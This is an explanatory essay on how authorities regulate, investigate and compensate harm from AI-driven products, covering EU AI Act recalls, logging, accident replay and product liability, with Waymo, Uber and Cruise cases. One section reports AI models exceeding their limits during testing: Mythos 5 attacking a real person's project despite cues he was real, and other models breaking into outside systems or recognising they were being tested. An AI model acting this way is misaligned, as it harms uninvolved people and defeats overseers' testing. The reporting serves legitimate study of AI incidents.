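Fifteen working days is a short time to retrain a detector and test it properly. A realistic first order would therefore restrict how the robots are used, for example by keeping them out of aisles where people kneel, and the repair can follow.

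Authorities will not necessarily use the Article 79 procedure for the robot or the doll. If the law on a Section A product already has an equivalent procedure, they use that one. For machinery, they rely on the Machinery Regulation and the Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020. The stages are much the same as under Article 79. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that many of the AI-specific duties do not yet apply.

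| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report a dangerous product and correct it | Makers of robots, toys, appliances and other products | Now |
| Reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring plan and serious incident reports | Providers of Annex III systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
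| The same duties | Providers of high-risk AI in Section A products, such as the doll | 2 August 2028 |
| Similar duties under machinery law | Makers of high-risk AI in machinery, such as the robot | By 2 August 2028, through the Commission's delegated act |

A manufacturer whose robot seriously injures a worker must report the danger to the authorities, but does not yet have to follow a monitoring plan designed for AI.

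### Recalling software

In a traditional recall, the maker asks customers to send the product back. Many never see the notice or don't act on it, so dangerous products stay in use for years. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system more broadly, to include taking it out of service or disabling it. The maker of internet-connected robots can disable them remotely overnight and list exactly which machines have received the change. It would have to visit only the warehouses that keep their robots offline.

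The same speed makes mistakes more dangerous, because a bad update reaches the whole fleet by morning, while a mechanic who fits a bad switch endangers only one warehouse. A cautious maker therefore updates a few robots first and keeps the previous version ready in case it has to reverse the change. Reverting is often the quickest correction, but it doesn't help if the previous version had the same weakness.

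An update can also destroy evidence. If the maker replaces the detector the night after an accident, the robot that hit the worker no longer contains the software that failed. Under Article 73, a provider must therefore inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The maker can still protect workers without delay by stopping the robots at once, and can then copy the software, settings and records from the robot in the accident before installing the correction.

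### Checking a repair nobody can read

After a repair to a light curtain, an inspector can look at the new switch. After a repair to the detector, she would find millions of slightly different numbers. She can still check the repair by comparing the old version with the new one:

1. She records a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. This lets her confirm later that the robots in use run the version she tested.
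2. She recreates the accident with the old version. If the old detector recognises the kneeling mannequin in her test, the new detector's success in the same test proves nothing.
3. She tests the new version in kneeling scenes that the maker has never seen, because the maker has probably trained it on pictures of the accident. By the rule of three, 300 such scenes without a miss suggest a miss rate below 1%.
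4. She runs both versions on the same large collection of ordinary scenes and looks for new failures.

The last step is needed even though the repair was about kneeling people, because retraining can also change how often the robots miss standing people. Suppose it cuts the misses among kneeling people from 24 to 4 in 400 test runs but raises the misses among standing people from 9 to 14 in 9,400. The warehouse has only 50 encounters a day with kneeling people and 4,900 with standing ones. The new version would therefore miss about 2.5 fewer kneeling people a day and about 2.6 more standing ones, so the robots would be no safer.

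The rise from 9 to 14 might also be luck, and running both versions on identical scenes helps her decide. Suppose the same nine scenes defeat both versions, and the new version fails in five others. If the two were equally good, each scene on which they disagree would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all five would go against the new version is

(½)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

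She has good reason to suspect a new fault. If the two versions had failed in entirely different scenes, 9 for the old and 14 for the new, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, and she would need to test more scenes before drawing a conclusion. Stored pictures make such tests easy to run, but she has to keep them secret, or the maker could train the next version to pass.

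She can do all of this without understanding how the detector works, but she needs the old version, a supply of realistic scenes and somebody who can do the statistics.

### Approving updates in advance

A full inspection after every update would be slow, and makers might leave known faults in place to avoid it. For medical devices, the FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan. When a maker applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software two years later.

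For example, a program might mark chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads them first. Its plan lets the maker retrain the program on images from new brands of X-ray machine. Each new version must find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a test set, and its performance on any brand already covered must not drop by more than one percentage point. If the maker adds a brand and the new version passes, hospitals receive it without another review. If performance drops four points on an older brand, the maker cannot release the new version under the plan, even though the plan allows retraining.

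Later the maker wants the program to declare some X-rays normal, so that no radiologist reads them. This is outside the plan and needs a new application, because a miss could now prevent a diagnosis instead of delaying it. The FDA's concern is whether anyone has assessed the risk, not how much the model has changed, so the new use needs an application even though it might not alter any of the model's numbers and the retraining may have altered them all.

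The EU's rule on changes planned in advance is similar. In both systems the regulator relies on a test that it approved before the new version existed. That works well if the test resembles actual use. If the plan had tested the robot's detector only on standing people, the bad repair would have passed.

### Waymo on California's freeways

In November 2026, California restricted a learned system because of its behaviour on the road, without waiting for an explanation. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's driverless cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, including on Route 101 and Interstate 280. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless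 cars, found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the order covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles, but its cars could still use city streets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By 30 November the company had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In American law, a recall obliges a company to remedy a defect. For driverless cars the remedy is often an update, and until it exists, only limits on where and how the cars drive protect people.

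The cars had repeatedly entered construction zones on freeways. They may have failed to recognise the cones, relied on an outdated map, or recognised the closure and planned a bad route. The department didn't need to know the cause before acting, because its permits let it exclude a type of road, and excluding freeways would keep the cars out of those zones whatever the fault was.

It also acted before anybody was hurt. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026). Such incidents would probably not count as serious under the AI Act's definition, so a European authority might never have received a report.

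The drawback of acting before the cause of a fault is known is that the order has to be broad. This one barred Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state, including those without roadworks, and moved trips onto streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo could not easily contest it by citing its good crash record, because that record excludes freeways. A narrower order, covering only freeways with closures, would have depended on the cars or the company knowing where the closures were, and a lack of that knowledge may have been the original fault.

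Lifting the restriction is harder to justify without a diagnosis. It stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The department has reason to ask for strong evidence, because Potter reports that Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 after safety problems, so whatever it changed before resuming was not enough. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The department could ask for the results and count every closure in which a specialist had to take over as a failure. By the rule of three, about 3,000 varied closures without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one wrongful entry in 1,000.

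### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's own first cases concern AI models rather than physical products. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. Of the groups in the table, only providers of advanced general-purpose models already have AI-specific duties to reduce risk and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August. It can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

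Borak (2026) reported that the Commission began in August with information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

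The Commission says this is not yet a formal investigation, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. According to CMS, the Commission's proposed rules for cases that can end in fines set formal steps for opening and closing proceedings and give companies a right to be heard and to see the file. A request for information does not trigger these steps or rights, though a company must still answer it. The Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with providers, and that it holds its stronger powers in reserve.

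It is uncertain how far those powers apply here. The AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers incidents during testing. The Commission could reply that a provider has to assess a model's risks before release, and that a break-in during a test is evidence of how well the provider did this. That argument seems stronger for a model the company later sold in the EU than for one it never released.

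A recall would affect far more than the provider. If the Commission recalled the language model inside the doll, the doll would stop talking, and every other product built on that model would lose it too. The threat of a recall is therefore powerful, but the Commission will be reluctant to carry it out.

### Who would do the checking

The AI Office had about 85 staff in early 2025, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that by 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. It has also filled the vacant post of lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

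That is enough people to ask good questions and examine a few models closely, but not many to check the answers of more than 30 companies, some of which employ thousands. In March 2026, before the powers took effect, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported. Providers can no longer refuse, but the Office must still be able to tell whether what they send is true. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers argued that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify such things as test results and computing power.

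The robot and the doll are outside the AI Office's remit. By default, the authority that already supervises a Section A product also supervises its AI, as the European Commission sets out in Article 74, so toy inspectors are responsible for the doll's language model. Their knowledge of how children misuse toys is valuable, but few are likely to have tested a language model. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still warned that enforcement would depend on member states designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

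Countries can share specialists, because the inspector's comparison of two detectors would work equally well in any member state. The AI Act provides for EU testing facilities to support national authorities. One laboratory with a secret, regularly renewed collection of warehouse scenes could test repairs for all of them. Local inspectors would still have to notice the problem, secure the robot and confirm that every warehouse had installed the corrected version.

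## Finding the cause of an accident

After an accident, an inspector needs to know how the maker built the robot and what happened in the aisle. In its 2020 report, the European Commission suggested requiring developers to disclose "the design parameters and metadata of datasets" when an accident occurs. Metadata are facts about the data, such as how many training pictures show someone kneeling, rather than the pictures themselves.

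The AI Act contains no separate duty of this kind. The technical file already covers the design choices and the origin of the data, and authorities can ask for it whether or not anybody has been hurt. Article 73 adds that a provider who has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The technical file improves on the proposal in one respect, because the company writes the design history before an accident gives it a motive to excuse its choices. But the provider has to give the information only to authorities, not to the injured worker or the public.

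Design information alone would rarely settle a case. The training records may lead the inspector to suspect that the detector relies on reflective vests, but she still needs the event log to find out whether this worker wore one, which version of the detector was running and whether the brakes worked.

### What a useful log contains

| Entry | Example from the robot's accident | Question it helps answer |
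|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera pictures from 30 seconds before the impact until the robot stands still and the worker is free | Could the camera see her, or had the picture frozen? |
| Software version and settings | Digital fingerprint of the detector; threshold of 0.5 | Which detector should the inspector test? |
| Outputs and confidence | "No person" in every picture, with a highest score of 0.31 | Did the detector miss her narrowly or completely? |
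| Commands and movement | No command to brake; speed of 1.5 metres per second | Did the failure lie in the detector or in the brakes? |
| Human actions | The operator approved a restart eight seconds earlier; nobody pressed a stop button | What did people do, and what could they have done? |
| Time | Every entry stamped by the same clock | In what order did things happen? |

The log must include detection scores below the threshold. If the robot records only the people it detects, the worker it missed will not appear in the log.

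A common clock matters because the delays are short. Suppose the detector's log shows it recognised the worker at 14:32:07.2, and the wheel controller's log shows braking began at 14:32:07.6. If the clocks agree, the robot travelled another 60 centimetres before braking, and the inspector should look for a fault between the detector and the brakes. But if the controller's clock is 0.4 seconds ahead of the detector's, the robot began braking as soon as the detector recognised the worker.

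A camera that takes 20 pictures a second, at 100 kilobytes each, fills about 115 gigabytes in a 16-hour day, so the maker will probably let the robot overwrite old pictures and save only those from the minutes around a trigger. That trigger should not depend on the detector, because a robot that failed to detect a person may also fail to register that it hit her. Contact with the bumper, a sudden change in wheel speed or a worker pressing a button could each serve as the trigger.

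### What the law requires products to record

| Rule | What the product must record | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Section A products |
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | Interventions in the software and versions installed after sale, traceable for five years | From 20 January 2027 |
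| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety functions | Data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU rules on event data recorders | Speed, braking and the state of safety systems just before, during and just after a collision | All new cars and vans since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision | Since January 2021 |

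Article 12 gives the purposes that logs must serve, but sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely. Those systems must record such things as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. The doll's maker could log crashes and restarts, leave out what the doll said, and argue that this was enough. The unfinished European standard on logging could settle whether it is. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if a child's parents take a year to find out what happened.

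The Machinery Regulation is more concrete, but its rule on recording safety-related decisions covers only "self-evolving" systems. The robot's maker could argue, as it might over classification, that its detector stopped evolving before sale. The duty to log software versions would still apply. Both sets of records are kept only to show an authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies. An authority investigating an accident can make such a request, but neither rule gives an injured worker a right to the records.

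Recorders in ordinary cars capture how the car moved, while those for automated lane keeping mainly show whether the person or the system was driving. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 also require a record of exchanges with a remote operator. None of these records has to include how the software classified each object around the car. In the best-known accident with an automated car, those classifications were the most revealing part of the record.

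### Tempe, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and the car's response |
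|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
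| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, and the radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the impact without reporting a fault. It failed to predict her path largely because the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The software therefore repeatedly treated the woman, who had been walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no history of movement. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Two and a half seconds before impact, the car was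 about 48 metres from her and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits.

The design of the emergency response then used up most of the remaining time. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when a situation called for harder braking than the system's limits allowed, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If the limited braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the wait began. It needed about 21 metres to stop at the hardest braking that police considered possible on that road, not counting the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

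The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so this is probably a favourable estimate.

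The person in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such failures. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. These three records are much stronger evidence than her recollection because they came from separate sources.

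Video can also mislead, because it may show less than a person at the scene could have seen. On the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before the impact, which could suggest that nobody had time to react. But when police returned at the same hour with an officer standing in for her, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An inspector who watches the robot's recordings should likewise check what a person in the aisle could have seen.

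The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's safety management. The company's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. It had cameras that could reveal inattention but seldom checked the footage. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and the NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This loss of vigilance comes from watching a machine that usually works, and is closely related to automation bias.

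### How much the investigators could explain

None of these findings depends on knowing which calculation led the perception software to classify the woman as a vehicle and later as a bicycle, but they were specific enough to act on. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. According to *Fortune* (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim deserves some caution because Uber's engineers knew which accident the software had to avoid.

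The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that investigators can sometimes find the cause of an accident without being able to explain a neural network. But this was possible largely because Uber's system classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate stages. Each stage left its own log entries, so investigators could find the point at which a correct detection led to a wrong prediction. Some newer systems use one network to turn camera pictures directly into steering and braking commands. A log of such a system might contain only the pictures and the commands, so investigators would have to work out by experiment what went wrong in between.

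The investigators also depended on Uber's cooperation. The company supplied a playback of the sensor data and the detailed record of classifications. Investigators compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's separate control modules, and the two agreed on how the car had moved. However, the Volvo modules had no record of how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so this crucial evidence came from Uber alone.

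### Cruise had the record but did not tell the whole story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

Investigators could also explain much of the Cruise robotaxi accident without examining the inside of a neural network. An engineering firm found that the car had mistaken a frontal impact for a side collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that fed the collision-detection system could detect only the woman's raised leg, according to the firm's findings, quoted in The Autopian. Cruise acknowledged in its recall filing, published by the US National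 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground, its cars might pull over when they should stay put.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation into what the company had told regulators about the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The full video was available at 2:14 on the morning after the crash, but the company's software notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with federal and state regulators. Cruise's representatives planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", and did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

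Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day. But its written report, which had to describe events after the crash, left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in its next report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the car's second movement. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accept three years of conditions in exchange for a deferred prosecution.

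Accounts differ on how deliberate the omission was. Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. That admission is stronger evidence than the conclusion of a law firm working for the company, though companies also settle charges to avoid a trial.

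An authority should not rely on the maker's summary of its own log. On the night of the crash, police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, and in return received a 14-second clip that did not show the dragging. An inspector would do better to copy the complete record at the scene, note its digital fingerprint and watch it to the end. The record must also continue after the first impact, because a log that stopped there would have missed the dragging.

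EU law lets inspectors demand such records, but they have to know what to ask for. The EU requires independent investigation bodies for accidents in aviation, rail and shipping, but not for accidents with robots or toys. Labour inspectors, police or market surveillance authorities will usually investigate those, and few of them have the NTSB's experience.

### Replaying the accident

When the log shows what happened but not why, investigators can rerun the recorded situation many times, change one factor and compare how often the system fails. Suppose the inspector recreates the robot's accident with the detector it used that day and a kneeling mannequin holding a box. In 100 runs in a dim aisle, the robot misses the mannequin 82 times. It misses 79 times with brighter lamps, 80 times with the previous version of the detector and 24 times without the box. With 100 runs per condition, a difference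 of up to about 11 misses could easily be chance, so she has no good evidence that the dim lighting or the detector update caused more misses, but the box clearly did.

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that are each enough to produce the failure on their own. If dim light and the box were each enough to hide the worker, removing only one would leave the miss rate near 82%, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She should therefore also run a test with brighter lamps and no box.

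Replay can also test a system's own account of why it acted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by a real person who had no part in the test. In its written reasoning, the model treated this person as a simulated character. A natural explanation was that it had made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the person was real.

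Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by going back to a point just before the attack, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier steps. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so that nobody could be harmed.

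Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 additions. But when they asked it directly, it usually acknowledged after about four additions that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake about the target therefore doesn't explain the attacks well. The researchers suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. An investigator who read only the log might have accepted the model's stated reason.

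### When replay fails

Replaying an accident requires the exact version of the system that failed, which an update may have overwritten. The doll is harder to replay than the robot because its language model may run on another company's computers, and that company may have withdrawn the version involved. An inspector would also need the doll's instructions and the earlier conversation, since the same model can answer the same question differently after a different exchange. AISI's researchers had detailed transcripts but still had to simulate the responses the model would have received from websites and tools.

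Randomness can hide a real fault when investigators rerun a system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 original test runs. If that is the true rate, a single rerun would be free of such actions about four times out of five, and the chance of ten clean reruns in a row would still be nearly 10%. An investigator would need 13 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%. The robot's detector usually gives the same score to the same picture, but small differences in timing and position can change what the camera records.

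A system that recognises a test may behave differently in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the model stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked far less often in those scenarios than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The robot's detector cannot recognise a test, but it may still respond differently to a mannequin than to a person.

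A successful replay can establish that the box hid the worker, or that a direct prohibition restrained Mythos 5 better than facts about its target did, but it cannot explain why training produced a system that behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that training might have favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about the training process needed to test this. The disclosure of design and data that the Commission suggested in 2020 would be most useful once replay has narrowed down what to look for.

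## Compensating the injured and giving makers a reason to take care

The worker still needs money for her operation and lost wages after learning that a box hid her from the robot's detector. She, or an insurer that has paid her bills, has to claim it, usually from the maker. The outcome also affects other people's safety, because a maker that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them.

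### Why inspections and lawsuits need each other

A government can set safety rules in advance, make companies pay for harm afterwards, or do both. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that bear on the choice:

1. Who knows the risk. The robot's maker usually knows its detector, and the cost of improving it, better than an authority does. Liability makes use of that knowledge because it leaves the choice of precaution to the maker.
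2. Who can pay. A company with €400,000 cannot lose more than €400,000, however many people its robots injure. A safety rule binds it anyway.
3. Who escapes suit. Victims may not know what hurt them, may be unable to prove it, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. An inspector can enforce a safety rule without waiting for them.
4. What administration costs. Court cases are expensive, but they arise only after harm. Inspectors also spend time on products that would never have hurt anyone.

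Opacity makes liability and regulation less effective. The maker may not know which precaution to take, the regulator knows even less, and a victim who cannot show why the robot kept moving may lose her case or never bring it. Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better.

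An example with invented figures shows how much proof matters. Suppose a heat sensor costs €5,000 per robot and cuts the chance of a €1 million accident during the robot's working life from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from €10,000 to €2,000. A maker that always had to pay for its accidents would fit the sensor, because the €5,000 expense would save it an expected €8,000 in compensation.

Now suppose that opacity halves the victim's chance of proving her case, from certainty to 50%. The maker saves only €4,000 and skips the sensor, although fitting it would have prevented €8,000 of expected harm for €5,000. If q is the chance that the victim wins, the sensor is worth buying for the maker when

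q × (1% − 0.2%) × €1,000,000 > €5,000,

which means that q must be above 62.5%.

A maker's lack of money has the same effect. If the maker owns only €400,000, the sensor saves it at most €3,200, even if victims always win. Insurance would ensure the worker is paid, but it preserves the maker's incentive only if the insurer charges less for robots with the sensor.

The authority could require the sensor. That works if it knows the figures, but the same rule would waste €5,000 on every robot in a warehouse that people never enter. The law could also make losing more expensive. If the maker had to pay €2 million in the half of cases it lost, the sensor would again save it €8,000. American courts can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, but EU product liability covers only the loss. The EU has instead tried to make cases easier to prove. If that raised the victim's chance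 of winning from 50% to 70%, the sensor would save the maker €5,600, so the maker would buy it.

The calculation leaves out other reasons for care. Accidents lead to recalls and lost customers, and most engineers do not want to hurt people. Even so, some makers will skip the sensor because of its price.

In the liability part of its 2020 report, the European Commission considered clarifying how product liability applied to software and easing the victim's burden of proof. It also asked whether operators of especially risky AI should be strictly liable, as operators of cars and aircraft are in many countries, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The Commission made two proposals in 2022, one of which became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have left strict liability for operators to a later review, but it never became law.

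### The worker brings a claim

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Suppose the maker sells the robot in spring 2027, and that autumn it crushes the leg of a worker kneeling to pick up a label.

She can sue the robot's maker. If another company developed the detector, she can sue that company too, and each is liable to her for the whole loss. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If the maker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. The warehouse owner is not a manufacturer, so any claim against the owner depends on national law.

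In many countries, a public accident insurer pays the injured worker first and then tries to recover the money from the maker. The directive lets the insurer bring the worker's claim. This probably strengthens makers' incentive to take care, because an insurer sees many similar accidents and can afford an expert whose fee would be more than the worker could hope to win.

The claimant still bears the burden of proof. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the circumstances a court must consider favour the worker. The detector is meant to prevent injuries, so failing to prevent one counts against it, as it would with a smoke alarm. The court must also consider foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration. A warning in the instructions to stop the robots before anyone kneels cannot make an otherwise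 defective robot safe.

An accident does not by itself prove a defect, because no detector finds everyone. If the robot missed one person in 10 million, a court might decide that the public could not expect better. If it missed 6% of kneeling people, the rate given in the technical file, the worker would have a strong case. A judge may be the first person outside the company to decide whether the robot's miss rate was acceptable.

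She cannot win merely by showing that the next version of the detector recognises kneeling people, because a better product or update does not by itself make the old one defective. Without this rule, makers might hesitate to release a correction for fear that it would look like an admission of a defect.

### Getting hold of the evidence

The worker does not have the technical file, and the maker probably has the event log. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Her medical records, a colleague's account and a photograph of the aisle may be enough.

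The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. She would do well to ask for the log, the version of the detector and the test results for kneeling people. Asking for the detector's weights would lead to a longer argument about secrecy, and few lawyers could use them. The court can also order the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's recitals, this evidence can include documents that the maker has to compile for the case, such as a table of misses by posture.

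The maker can also ask for her evidence. But the directive does not cover evidence held by third parties, so if the warehouse owner has the logs, she depends on national rules to obtain them. The directive also does not specify how long anyone must keep evidence.

### What the court presumes

Even after disclosure, she may have a score of 0.31 that nobody can explain. The directive therefore contains rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts as proved unless the other side disproves them.

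| What the worker establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has not disclosed the evidence it had to disclose | A defect | The maker withholds the event log |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The robot cannot record its software versions as machinery law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | A defect | The robot drives into someone standing in full view in a bright aisle |
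| The robot is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | The detector often misses kneeling people, and the robot hit one |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the detector missed her |

The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove does the most to help victims of opaque systems. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity. Under them, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or how its characteristics make her case hard to prove. She must give reasons why proof is too difficult, but need not prove the difficulty.

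She still has to show that a defect is likely, and may need an expert to do so. Replaying the accident with a kneeling mannequin is much cheaper than explaining the detector, and it may be enough. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so courts in different countries may require different levels of proof.

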